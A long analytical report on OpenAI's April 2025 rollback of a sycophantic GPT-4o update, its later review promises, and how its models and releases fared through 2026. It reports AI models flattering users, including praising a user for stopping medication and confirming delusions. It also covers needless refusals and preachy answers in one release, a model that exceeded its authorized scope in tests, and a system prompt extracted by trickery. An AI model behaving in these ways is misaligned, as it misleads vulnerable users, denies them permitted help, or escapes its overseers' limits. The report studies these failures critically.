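With a 28% chance of serious sycophancy, holding the update makes sense if releasing a sycophantic one would do more than about 3.6 times as much harm as a delay. That condition seems easy to meet for a product with hundreds of millions of users, especially if the delay is only a few days to test for the suspected fault.

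### From release to rollback

OpenAI started the rollout on a Thursday and finished it the next day. It didn't promote the update much, and in the release notes it described only "subtle changes" to how the model responded and better handling of memories and scientific problems. But Altman announced on X that the update had improved both the model's intelligence and its personality.

| Date in April 2025 | What happened |
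|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI begins the rollout |
| Friday 25 | The update reaches all users |
| Saturday 26 | OpenAI monitors early use, and complaints spread online |
| Sunday 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as it expected, and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 | OpenAI starts a full rollback, and its ChatGPT teams meet to find the cause |
| Tuesday 29 | The rollback reaches free users first and paying users later in the day, and OpenAI publishes its first explanation |

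The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) includes an article from 26 April in which Altman admits that GPT-4o "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, and promises a fix. OpenAI's post says that the problem had become clear by Sunday, the next day. Altman may have learned of it from users, so his remark doesn't prove that he knew before the release.

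The complaints ranged from funny to alarming. One person asked ChatGPT about a plan to sell excrement on a stick, and it called the plan genius, in an exchange Willison reproduced from Reddit. The user's post said ChatGPT had also encouraged them to invest $30,000. According to Axios, users reported that ChatGPT said it was proud of them when they told it they had stopped taking their medication.

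#### The change to the system prompt

On Sunday night, OpenAI made an emergency fix by changing ChatGPT's system prompt. OpenAI didn't publish either version, but somebody had extracted both by tricking ChatGPT into revealing them, and Willison compared the two. OpenAI had replaced instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe" with instructions to be warm but honest, to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

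This made it look as if the old prompt had caused the problem. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, encouraged that impression when he wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI later said that the line about matching the user's vibe was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. If so, the line can't explain why the flattery became so much worse that week, although it may have strengthened the model's existing tendency to flatter.

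The flattery came mainly from the model's weights. The newsletter Interconnects pointed out that the update was a new set of weights, and Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Decoder, argued that prompting can't easily undo a habit learned in training. OpenAI wrote that the new prompt reduced much of the harm, but gave no measurements. The company evidently considered the prompt insufficient, because it began replacing the whole model the next day.

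The replacement took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. By late Tuesday, all users had the older version, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI described the restored model as "an earlier version with more balanced behavior". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was the sycophantic late-March version, which employees called GG.

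OpenAI kept GG rather than going back further because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it. The company's release notes for 27 March described a model that wrote cleaner code, followed detailed instructions better and seemed to understand what users meant even when they didn't say it explicitly. It had also just reached second place on LM Arena (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*). LM Arena ranks models by which of two answers people prefer, so a high rank is not evidence against sycophancy and may even result from it.

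OpenAI had trained these abilities and the personality into one set of weights, so it couldn't restore an older personality while keeping the newer coding skills. It could have gone back to the version before GG and accepted worse code for some weeks, or kept GG and relied on an instruction against flattery, like the one it had just written for HH. OpenAI's first post promised changes to system prompts but didn't say whether GG ran with the new instruction.

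If OpenAI had tested HH for sycophancy only against GG, the increase would have looked smaller than against an older, less flattering model. Suppose a test allows each update to endorse up to five percentage points more bad ideas than the one before. A model that started at 10% could reach 35% after five updates without ever failing the test. A fixed limit, such as no more than 15%, would stop this drift.

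The five major GPT-4o updates in a year make such drift possible, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it happened because the company has not published sycophancy scores for HH, GG or the versions before them.

### Tests after the rollback

Outsiders soon began to ask whether the rollback had worked. On 8 May, Steven Adler (2025), who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, published *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* He criticized OpenAI for not running the right tests, but also questioned whether a sycophancy test would have given a clear warning. He worried that preventing misbehavior might be much harder than people assumed.

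After the rollback, a CNN journalist asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god (CNN, 2025). ChatGPT offered to explore the idea philosophically or metaphorically, then added that no evidence supports the claim that any human is literally a deity. Grok, xAI's chatbot, simply told her that she wasn't. ChatGPT's answer was correct, if accommodating, but one answer can't show how often a model flatters people. The question was also an easy test, because a mildly sycophantic model would still be unlikely to tell a stranger that she is divine.

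More systematic tests came later. In June 2025, Anthropic included GPT-4o in an evaluation of OpenAI's models, but warned that many of its findings would not apply to ChatGPT because it had used the API, which lacks some of the product's instructions and safety filters. This especially limits what the evaluation can show about the rollback, since the instruction against flattery was in ChatGPT's system prompt.

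Spiral-Bench, a test of how strongly models reinforce a user's delusions, appeared after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default. Its developer, Sam Paech, found that GPT-4o still tended to flatter. In one example, it told the user, "You're not crazy. You're not paranoid. You're awake." GPT-5 had the best score, with 87 points, The Decoder reported. Claude 4 Sonnet scored below GPT-4o. These results fit the claim that the rollback left a good deal of sycophancy in place, but they don't measure how much it removed. That would have required testing HH and GG on the same prompts, and HH was publicly available for only a few days.

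### A fast correction or an overruled warning

The episode can be seen as a process that worked in the end. OpenAI changed the system prompt about two days after the rollout finished and replaced the model two days after that. It then publicly admitted its mistake and explained its review process in more detail than before. Willison, who had found the first post thin, was delighted with the second and compared it to a good postmortem on a service outage. By comparison, OpenAI took 25 days to restore GPT-5.2's Extended setting in 2026.

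Speed matters less, though, if the release was avoidable. Willison himself thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. OpenAI's testers had sensed the problem before release, whereas there is no sign that anyone noticed the fault behind the February 2024 gibberish in advance. More sensitive tests would have helped in April 2025, but OpenAI could have prevented the release by giving more weight to its testers' judgment.

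HH could have caused harm even in a few days, because it was ChatGPT's default model and some people asked it about their medication. The rollback also ended only the most extreme version of the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people in harmful conversations that lasted weeks or months, which a model online for less than a week can't explain on its own.

OpenAI probably acted so quickly because HH's flattery was ridiculous and people shared the worst examples. GG flattered users less blatantly, and the puzzling emails Altman received about ChatGPT in March came from people who were thrilled with it. Those emails didn't lead to a rollback, and a month later OpenAI went back to GG.

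## What OpenAI promised and how later releases compare

On 2 May 2025, three days after restoring the late-March version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT, OpenAI promised six changes to how it reviews and announces updates. Much of that work is internal, but outsiders can look at what OpenAI publishes, which models it holds back and which faults still reach users.

| Promise | What outsiders can check | Result by late November 2026 |
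|---|---|---|
| Treat bad behavior as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good | Models held back, and models released with known faults | OpenAI held back one model but released several with measured declines |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" phase in which volunteers test some updates early | Public invitations | No clear example for a model's behavior |
| Give spot checks more weight | Very little | Unknown, but obvious faults of tone still reached users |
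| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | System cards | Largely kept, with little detail about the tests |
| Test whether models follow the Model Spec | System cards | Kept for some principles |
| Announce every update, with its known limitations | Release notes | Kept at first, often broken later |

Some of these promises are much firmer than others. OpenAI wrote "we commit to blocking launches" over bad behavior, but it planned the alpha phase only "in some cases" and said it was "working to" improve its tests, so those two promises would be hard to break. The launch gate and the notice of updates are specific enough to check, as is OpenAI's statement elsewhere in the same post that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its review of new models.

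### Sycophancy scores since the rollback

OpenAI published its first sycophancy results with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company took conversations that resembled real use of ChatGPT, had the model answer, and gave each answer a score for how sycophantic it was. It used this score as a reward signal in training. It then compared the finished models in two ways:

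| Model | Offline score (lower is better) | Sycophantic answers in early A/B tests, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 | |
| GPT-5's fast model | 0.052 | 69% fewer for free users, 75% fewer for paying users |
| GPT-5's reasoning model | 0.040 | Not given |

The offline test used a fixed set of messages that could provoke a bad answer, while the A/B figures came from a random sample of real answers. The fast model's offline score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's, close to the fall in real use. Because the two methods differ so much, their agreement makes it fairly likely that GPT-5 really was less sycophantic. The A/B test also measured whether the model flattered users, which OpenAI's April trial did not do when it recorded whether users liked the new version.

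It is harder to tell how much flattery remained, because OpenAI didn't explain whether 0.145 is an average rating or a share of answers, and a 69% fall could take the rate from 10% to 3.1% or from 1% to 0.31%. The scores also don't show how bad the withdrawn update was, because OpenAI compared GPT-5 only with the latest GPT-4o. On the rollback, OpenAI wrote in the card that it had also changed the system prompt of the GPT-4o version that stayed in service, but that system prompts affect answers less than post-training does.

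A bigger worry is that OpenAI trained the model on a sycophancy score and then apparently tested it with the same kind of score. Suppose that 10 of every 100 answers are sycophantic, but the grader detects only 8 of them because the other 2 flatter the user subtly. If training removes 90% of the sycophancy the grader detects and none of the rest, the measured rate falls by 90%, from 8 to 0.8 per 100 answers, but the true rate falls by only 72%, from 10 to 2.8. Most of the remaining sycophancy is then of a kind the grader can't detect.

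Comparing the grader's scores with human judgments would show how much the grader misses. OpenAI reported such a comparison for its test of factual errors, where people agreed with the grader 75% of the time, but not for sycophancy.

#### What later cards measured instead

At least two later cards leave sycophancy out of their main results. OpenAI's table for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, has 13 categories, including emotional reliance but not sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the ChatGPT update of 6 August 2026, gives no sycophancy score in its results on safety, robustness, health and factual accuracy.

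By the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI had expanded its standard review to include tests of emotional reliance and of conversations with users who show signs of psychosis or mania. These tests partly measure sycophancy, since confirming a delusion is an extreme form of it. They don't cover everyday flattery, such as praise for the idea of a soggy cereal cafe, which is the kind most users noticed in April 2025.

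This gap mattered in October 2026, when OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna to use less "excessively flattering language". That implied that the version it had put into the free plan three weeks earlier flattered people too much, so some of the behavior of April 2025 had probably returned in a much milder form. OpenAI published scores for facts and health but none for flattery. According to Infobae, the AI news site Mixed pointed out that OpenAI's note had no sample conversations or comparative results on the change in tone. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Luna flattered more than its predecessor or how much the update helped.

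OpenAI warned that results from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because it changes its prompts, graders and policies over time. To find out whether flattery increased between GPT-5 and GPT-6, someone would have to run both models on the same prompts with the same grader. Willison found the GPT-5.1 card "somewhat frustrating" because it gave "vanishingly little detail" about what OpenAI's internal benchmarks test.

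Independent tests suggest some progress on the most dangerous kind of sycophancy, the encouragement of delusional thinking. According to Felesteen's *إنهاء سلوك "المجاملة المفرطة".. خطوة لإعادة ضبط "تشات جي بي تي*, research at the City University of New York, King's College London and the laboratory Transluce found that newer models such as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol were less inclined to encourage it.

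#### Better tests in other areas

OpenAI's offline evaluations did improve. Recent models scored almost perfectly on its older tests of forbidden content, so those tests no longer showed whether a new version was slightly worse. With GPT-5, the company reported results on harder conversations modeled on real ones, many with several exchanges. For GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5, OpenAI also estimated how often a model would produce forbidden content on a sample resembling ordinary traffic, with users' identities removed. Hard prompts are good at revealing a decline, and a sample of traffic shows how many people it would affect.

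The new tests can also produce misleading results. OpenAI traced a low score for GPT-5.5 on hateful content to requests for translations, which its policies allow. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's published health scores because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly. If OpenAI had strictly tied launch decisions to either result, it could have blocked or approved a model for the wrong reason.

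OpenAI has partly kept its promise to test models against the Model Spec. It added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Spec in December 2025 but did not publish its first dedicated tests for users under 18 until August 2026. It also keeps changing the Spec, so it has to keep updating the tests. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* dates the most recent change to 29 October 2026.

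### Which updates came with tests and explanations

The April 2025 update was an incremental one, so OpenAI's treatment of small updates is a better guide to its promises than its treatment of big launches. The safety results it published for them vary a great deal:

| Update | Published safety results |
|---|---|
| 3 October 2025, GPT-5 Instant | A card, 24 days after the release |
| 22 January 2026, GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt | None in the release note |
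| 10 February 2026, GPT-5.2 Instant | None in the release note |
| 16 March 2026, GPT-5.3 Instant | None in the release note; the model's card covers an earlier version |
| 28 May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant | None in the release note; the model's card is older than the update |
| 6 August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | A card on the same day |
| 29 October 2026, GPT-6 Luna | An addendum to the card on the same day |

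On 3 October 2025, OpenAI changed how its default model responds to people in distress. It published the test results in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on 27 October, when millions of people had already been using the new version for weeks. Even less test information was available for the spring 2026 updates. OpenAI specified that its results for GPT-5.3 Instant applied to the version shipped on 26 February, so they don't cover the update of 16 March. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) is dated 5 May, so it can't cover a change made on 28 May.

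OpenAI may well have run all its tests on these updates without publishing the results. But it also ran its usual tests in April 2025, and outsiders learned what those tests lacked only after the rollback. The same-day cards of August and October 2026 are a clear improvement, especially the October one, because it covers an update that mainly changed the length and tone of answers.

#### Limitations in the release notes

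OpenAI had promised to explain known limitations when it announced incremental updates, and it did so in June 2025. When it upgraded ChatGPT's voice mode, OpenAI warned of small losses in audio quality and of rare "hallucinations" that sounded like advertisements, gibberish or background music. A note three days later listed what the new reasoning model o3-pro couldn't do, such as generate images.

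OpenAI's notes on the default model from February to May 2026 describe only improvements to its answers. OpenAI called GPT-5.2 Instant's answers "more measured and grounded", presented GPT-5.3 Instant as more accurate with fewer needless caveats, and covered the March correction to GPT-5.3 in one sentence. The May note on GPT-5.5 Instant mentions the loss of canvas, a writing and coding feature, but no weakness in the model's answers.

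VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.3 Instant's answers still sounded stilted in languages such as Korean and Japanese, and that its safety card showed worse results on sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI left both problems out of the release note, though it could have covered them in two sentences.

#### Updates without a notice

OpenAI also promised to tell users about updates "whether 'subtle' or not". Ten days later it announced a small change to GPT-4o's instructions that helped the model call the image generator at the right time.

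OpenAI has documented its updates less consistently since. The model release notes have an entry for the withdrawal of the o4-mini snapshot that OpenAI deployed around the start of June 2025, but none for its deployment. The January 2026 notes include nothing about the deliberate cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time on 10 January, which OpenAI disclosed in February together with the accidental one. The notes also have no entry for the "GPT-5.5 Instant June Update" that OpenAI compared its August 2026 models with, though that name may refer to the 28 May update if most users received it in June. OpenAI may have mentioned some of these updates elsewhere, since it keeps more than one page of notes and its executives often announce changes on X, but users shouldn't have to search several places to learn that the default model has changed.

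### The o4-mini snapshot withdrawn in June 2025

The first known rollback after the promises came within five weeks. OpenAI deployed a new snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, to improve the length of answers, but withdrew it on 6 June 2025 because content flags increased. These flags presumably mark text that may break OpenAI's rules.

OpenAI didn't say which rules were involved or how large the increase was. The snapshot may have produced more harmful text, or its answers may simply have been longer, leaving more text to flag. If flags were spread evenly over the text, answers 20% longer would produce about 20% more flags even if the sentences were no more harmful.

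This behavior was different from April's flattery, and without a published cause, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the same kind of training fault produced it. As in April, the fault got past the review before release. This time OpenAI's own monitoring detected it, so the company didn't have to wait for screenshots to spread online. That helps with faults the monitoring counts, but it would have missed sycophancy unless OpenAI had set it up to flag it, because most flattering answers break no content rules.

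### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

When GPT-5 became the default in August 2025, OpenAI immediately removed GPT-4o and the other older models from ChatGPT's menu. Users protested. According to a summary by Surge AI, a company that has people evaluate models, they found GPT-5 stiff and robotic and GPT-4o more personable. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told an interviewer that "not continuing to offer 4o, at least in the interim, was a miss", according to a copy of the interview on Techyes. He was surprised by how attached people were to a model's personality, and OpenAI promised not to remove old models again without warning. Turley also said the company was working to bring GPT-4o's "warmth" to GPT-5. Altman added that the result should annoy most users less than GPT-4o had.

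The promised alpha phase might have revealed this attachment, but only if OpenAI had told the volunteer testers that it was about to remove GPT-4o. Testers who dislike a new model have little reason to protest if they can switch back to the old one.

In OpenAI's own offline test, the restored GPT-4o was nearly three times as sycophantic as the model the company had just introduced, and paying users could keep choosing it for about six more months. A defense of this is that adults should be able to keep a product they like, especially after losing it overnight. But the people most attached to GPT-4o may have included some whom its agreeableness was harming, and letting users choose their model protects those people least.

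OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. The 15 days' notice was short but kept OpenAI's promise. It later gave users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API after it was retired from ChatGPT.

### Repeated corrections of tone

After GPT-5 came across as cold, OpenAI repeatedly adjusted the tone of its models. It made GPT-5.1 warmer in November 2025. Early in 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and then, within three weeks, more measured. GPT-5.2 also annoyed people by refusing harmless questions or answering them in a preachy way, and OpenAI promised that GPT-5.3 Instant, released on 3 March, would remove "overly defensive or moralizing preambles", VentureBeat reported.

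OpenAI corrected GPT-5.3 Instant after 13 days because it ended answers with teasers such as "You'll never believe…". It updated GPT-5.5 Instant 23 days after publishing the model's system card, to make answers shorter, with fewer bullet points. OpenAI says it worked in August on making the tone more consistent between quick answers and longer reasoning. The update that made GPT-6 Luna terser and less flattering came 22 days after that model's release.

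Some of this is normal, since taste in conversation varies and, as OpenAI wrote in March 2026, problems of tone "don't always show up in benchmarks". Quick corrections are also much better than slow ones. But if the spot checks had gained the influence that OpenAI promised, they would probably have caught a habit like the teasers, which an experienced tester should notice within a few conversations. Perhaps the testers did notice and OpenAI released the model anyway, as it had in April 2025, or perhaps nobody objected because each teaser seemed harmless on its own.

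The teasers deserve more attention than the bullet points because they invite the user to send another message. If OpenAI rewarded or selected models partly for keeping people in conversation, teasers would likely become more common, just as rewarding thumbs-up clicks favored agreement. But OpenAI gave no cause, and the model could just as well have learned the phrasing from web articles in its training data or from examples meant to teach it to offer further help.

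#### Where volunteers could have helped

An opt-in alpha phase seems well suited to faults of this kind, because volunteers would see the new style many times over several days. OpenAI's ChatGPT notes from 21 September to 30 October 2026 mention several tests open to users, but these are for features such as meeting notes, text messages from an agent and suggested replies in Codex. None lets users try a new tone before it becomes the default.

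The nearest thing was the November trial of the merged Chat and Work tabs. TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’* describes how OpenAI asked for users' reactions before a wider change in December. The users apparently didn't volunteer, since one wrote that they simply found the merge on their account. They complained about constant "would you like me to…" offers, close to the phrasing OpenAI had removed from GPT-5.3 in March.

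That could be an early sign of the same behavior returning, this time because of a change in product design. It could also be Work mode's usual style, now shown to people who preferred Chat. Testers found they could recover something like the old style by choosing "Latest" in the model menu, though OpenAI hadn't said whether that option would last. The alpha phase did let OpenAI hear the complaints while most users still had the old design.

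### Faults found before release and after it

OpenAI found some of the faults since May 2025 in its own tests before release, and apparently learned of others only once people were using the model:

| Release | Fault | When OpenAI found it | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini snapshot, June 2025 | More content flags | After release | Withdrew it within about a week |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Fast model worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech | Before release | Released it and promised improvements |
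| GPT-5, August 2025 | Cold tone | After release | Made it warmer and restored GPT-4o |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | Worse on emotional reliance than the October version | Before release | Released it |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Preachy answers and needless refusals | After release | Corrected them in GPT-5.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Teasers | After release | Updated it after 13 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Worse on a self-harm test | Before release | Released it and kept monitoring |
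| GPT-6 Luna, 7 October 2026 | Flattering language | After release | Updated it after 22 days |
| GPT-6 Luna, 29 October 2026 | More factual errors | Before release | Released it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | Before release | Shelved the public release |

Before a release, OpenAI tends to find the faults it can score, but problems with tone tend to turn up later. Its tests have become better at finding problems, but only one of the problems in this table that it found in advance stopped a launch.

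The table is bound to make the launch gate look weaker than it is, because OpenAI normally has no reason to tell anyone when it rejects a candidate. The gate could have blocked dozens of updates since May 2025 without outsiders knowing. A yearly count of candidates held back for their behavior, even without details, would let outsiders judge how often the gate works.

#### Two releases that tested the promise

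The August 2026 update comes closest to repeating the April 2025 decision. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on an offline self-harm test, but OpenAI released it because online experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI promised to investigate why the results differed. In May 2025, it had committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements" even when A/B tests looked good. The offline test was a proxy measurement, but OpenAI relied on the online results instead.

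OpenAI had some reasons to launch despite the decline. The offline test simulates users who deliberately push the model toward bad answers, so a decline there may hardly matter in practice. OpenAI also checked for harmful responses in the online experiment this time, whereas in April 2025 it had mainly measured whether people liked the model. And a promise to take behavior seriously as a reason to block a launch can't mean that every statistically significant decline blocks one, since even tiny declines are significant in a large enough test.

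The strength of that defense depends on the size of the online experiment. If the update raised the share of relevant conversations containing an undesirable response from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, OpenAI would have to judge about 235,000 conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, by the formula used earlier for laziness. OpenAI has enough traffic to do this, but it published neither the number of conversations nor the rates, so its statement that it "did not observe an increase" is hard to evaluate.

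The update of GPT-6 Luna on 29 October 2026 raises a similar problem. OpenAI lists hallucination, the invention of facts, among the behaviors that could block a launch, yet it released a version that it knew hallucinated more. The health scores fell most on the harder questions, from 27.2 to 22.8. OpenAI can answer that the model was still more accurate than August's GPT-5.6 Luna, but judging each version only against an earlier one risks gradual drift, as GPT-4o's updates did. OpenAI hasn't published a fixed limit on factual errors for new versions.

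#### GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a model's behavior can stop its launch. In late September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. An AI agent exceeds its scope when, for example, it changes files that a user only asked it to read.

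The fault would have mattered in ChatGPT because OpenAI uses the older GPT-6 Astra to power "dots", agents that keep working between conversations and can act in apps the user has connected. The company's notes up to 30 October list no release of GPT-6.1 Astra, although OpenAI added GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra to ChatGPT's Work mode on 29 September and 26 October. So OpenAI apparently judged each model separately and was willing to give up a flagship release.

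This decision is stronger than any OpenAI made after earlier regressions, and it is what the first promise called for. It is less clear how much the decision shows about OpenAI's handling of sycophancy. An agent that oversteps its permissions can visibly damage a customer's files or accounts, and users are unlikely to prefer it in an A/B test. But a slightly too flattering model does its damage slowly and may raise the number of daily users.

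### Engagement, warmth and user choice

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to employees in October 2025. He wrote that OpenAI was under its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

The following month OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which had a warmer tone. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 API with improved coding capabilities and new developer features* linked this tone to weaker results on sensitive topics. On the test of emotional reliance, the Instant version's score fell from 0.986 to 0.945, so the share of failed answers to deliberately hard prompts rose from 1.4% to 5.5%.

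The timing doesn't establish that OpenAI gave up some safety to win users back. Turley had announced in August, two months before the memo, that OpenAI planned to make GPT-5 warmer. OpenAI released its update for people in distress in the same month as the Code Orange, and the update greatly improved the scores. GPT-5.1 still did far better than the 15 August version, which had failed 31.2% of the same test. OpenAI could also reach its goal of 5% more daily users without flattery, through faster answers or a useful new feature.

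The memo is better evidence about incentives. It shows that the head of ChatGPT saw a safer model as a commercial problem and gave his staff a numerical target for daily use. OpenAI published no comparable target for sycophancy. A team with a usage target to reach by December and only a general commitment to good behavior will probably favor usage in borderline decisions, even if nobody intends harm.

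OpenAI's case for warmth is reasonable. A cold assistant isn't automatically more honest, and people in distress may stop listening to it. The October 2025 version suggests that the two aims are compatible, since OpenAI trained it to use supportive language and it had the best emotional-reliance score of the four Instant and Thinking versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 tested together. But in an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, models fine-tuned to sound warmer made more errors and confirmed more false beliefs. Warmth seems to be safe only when the developer also trains against its side effects and measures them.

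By January 2026, users could select a base style for ChatGPT and adjust its warmth and use of emoji separately, so OpenAI didn't have to find one personality for hundreds of millions of people. This should reduce the pressure to change the default back and forth, though OpenAI kept changing it all year. But a model that passes a sycophancy test at its default setting might fail at the warmest one, much as the goblin habit was concentrated in a single personality. OpenAI could check this by running its sycophancy test at each setting. If it published the results, users could see whether choosing a warmer setting makes the model more sycophantic.

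## Why safeguards weaken in long conversations with vulnerable users

ChatGPT can answer one message from a distressed person well and still fail the same person hundreds of messages later. OpenAI acknowledged this most clearly in *Helping people when they need it most*, a post of 26 August 2025, where it wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when a user first mentions suicide, but much later in the same chat write something that its safeguards were meant to prevent.

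It isn't clear that this weakness was a regression, because OpenAI published no scores showing that older versions coped better. But an update that makes a model more agreeable could easily worsen the weakness, and a test that grades one answer at a time could miss the change.

### How earlier messages change later answers

OpenAI didn't explain why the training degrades, but a likely reason is that the model generates each token based on the text so far. At the start of a conversation, that text is little more than the system prompt and one distressed message, which probably resembles the examples used in safety training. After 300 messages, it is mostly the conversation, including the model's own replies. If those replies have gone along with a user's belief, the model is more likely to do so again.

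Suppose a model's reply has a 1% chance of being bad if all its earlier replies in the conversation were good, and a 10% chance if any of them was bad. A test of first replies would find a failure rate of 1%. But a conversation with 200 replies would have an 87% chance of including at least one bad reply, and would include about 12 on average, compared with 2 if bad replies had no effect on later ones.

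OpenAI's tests offer some evidence for this. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), its offline tests are typically very long conversations "seeded with undesired behavior from past models", so the model has to write a good reply after a run of bad ones. In conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the 15 August 2025 version of GPT-5's fast model did so only 25% of the time. The test exaggerates how often the model fails, because OpenAI built it from cases its models were handling badly. But the 3 October version scored 94%, so a model can evidently learn to reply well after earlier bad replies.

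ChatGPT also has classifiers, programs that check replies and block those that break the rules. OpenAI admitted that the classifiers sometimes let harmful content through because they rated it as less serious than it was. A classifier that checks only the latest exchange can't detect a danger that has built up gradually, though OpenAI didn't say how much of a conversation its classifiers check.

Starting a new chat removes the old messages but not necessarily their effect. ChatGPT's memory can carry a user's themes into the next conversation, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. If the memory contains a note that the user is developing a revolutionary theory, ChatGPT may treat the theory as established in the new chat, without any record of the sleepless nights that would have worried a friend. A new chat can also hide danger, because someone who expressed suicidal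 intent yesterday may ask a question today that looks harmless by itself. In August 2025, OpenAI was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately in that case.

Until that autumn, OpenAI's standard safety tests covered suicide and self-harm but not delusions, mania or emotional reliance on ChatGPT. The company created tests for these in time for its October update, and ran them on the August version of GPT-5 only after it had become the default model.

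### How many people may be affected

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, gives the company's first estimates of how common these conversations are:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
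| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI had claimed 500 million weekly users in April, of whom 0.07% would be 350,000 people and 0.15% would be 750,000. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and used a detection system to look for matching conversations. It warned that small differences in method could change the results considerably. A system that catches a useful share of the real cases will also raise some false alarms, and when a condition is rare, even a few of these can skew the estimates.

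Suppose 50 out of every 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 80% of them would find 40 and miss 10. If it also wrongly flagged 0.03% of everyone else, that would add 30 people, for a total of 70, or 0.07%. The published estimate would then be 40% too high, and nearly half of the people it counted would be false alarms. OpenAI didn't publish its detector's error rates or say whether it had corrected the estimates for them.

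The weekly figures also understate how many people are affected over a year, unless the same people show these signs every week. They can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone ill, because people also have these symptoms without using it and OpenAI didn't compare its users with similar people who don't use chatbots.

If people with signs of psychosis or mania write about as much as other users, only one in seven of their messages contains such a sign. These conversations are difficult partly because the other six look ordinary, but the model has to take the seventh into account to answer them safely.

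#### Two studies of heavy use

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of emotional use of ChatGPT. In one, OpenAI collected over 4,000 survey responses from users and analyzed conversations automatically. It found that emotional conversations were rare overall but common among a small group of heavy users.

The other was an experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT for about a month. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. People who spent more time with ChatGPT tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it by the end.

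That result doesn't establish that heavy use causes loneliness. The researchers didn't assign how much time people spent with ChatGPT, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot. An average over 981 people is little help in studying psychosis or mania, because at OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, a group that size would probably include no affected people in a given week. The studies do suggest that long conversations and vulnerability often occur together, and if they do, the safeguards are least reliable for the people who need them most.

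### The update of 3 October 2025

In August, OpenAI gave an example of a danger ChatGPT might miss. After two nights without sleep, a user enthusiastically says they have realized they are invincible and can therefore drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play and reinforce the belief by asking curious questions. OpenAI was preparing an update that would have the model explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest.

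OpenAI released the update to GPT-5's fast model on 3 October. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating the model's. OpenAI measured the results in three ways:

| Area | Fewer bad replies in real use than on 15 August | Fewer bad replies than GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Acceptable replies in an automated test, August and October versions |
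|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

All three methods showed a clear improvement, but its size depends heavily on who was judging. In the automated test for psychosis and mania, the share of bad replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. The clinicians found a drop of only 39%. One would have expected their figure to be larger, because they compared the new version with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had described as worse than GPT-5 in mental-health emergencies.

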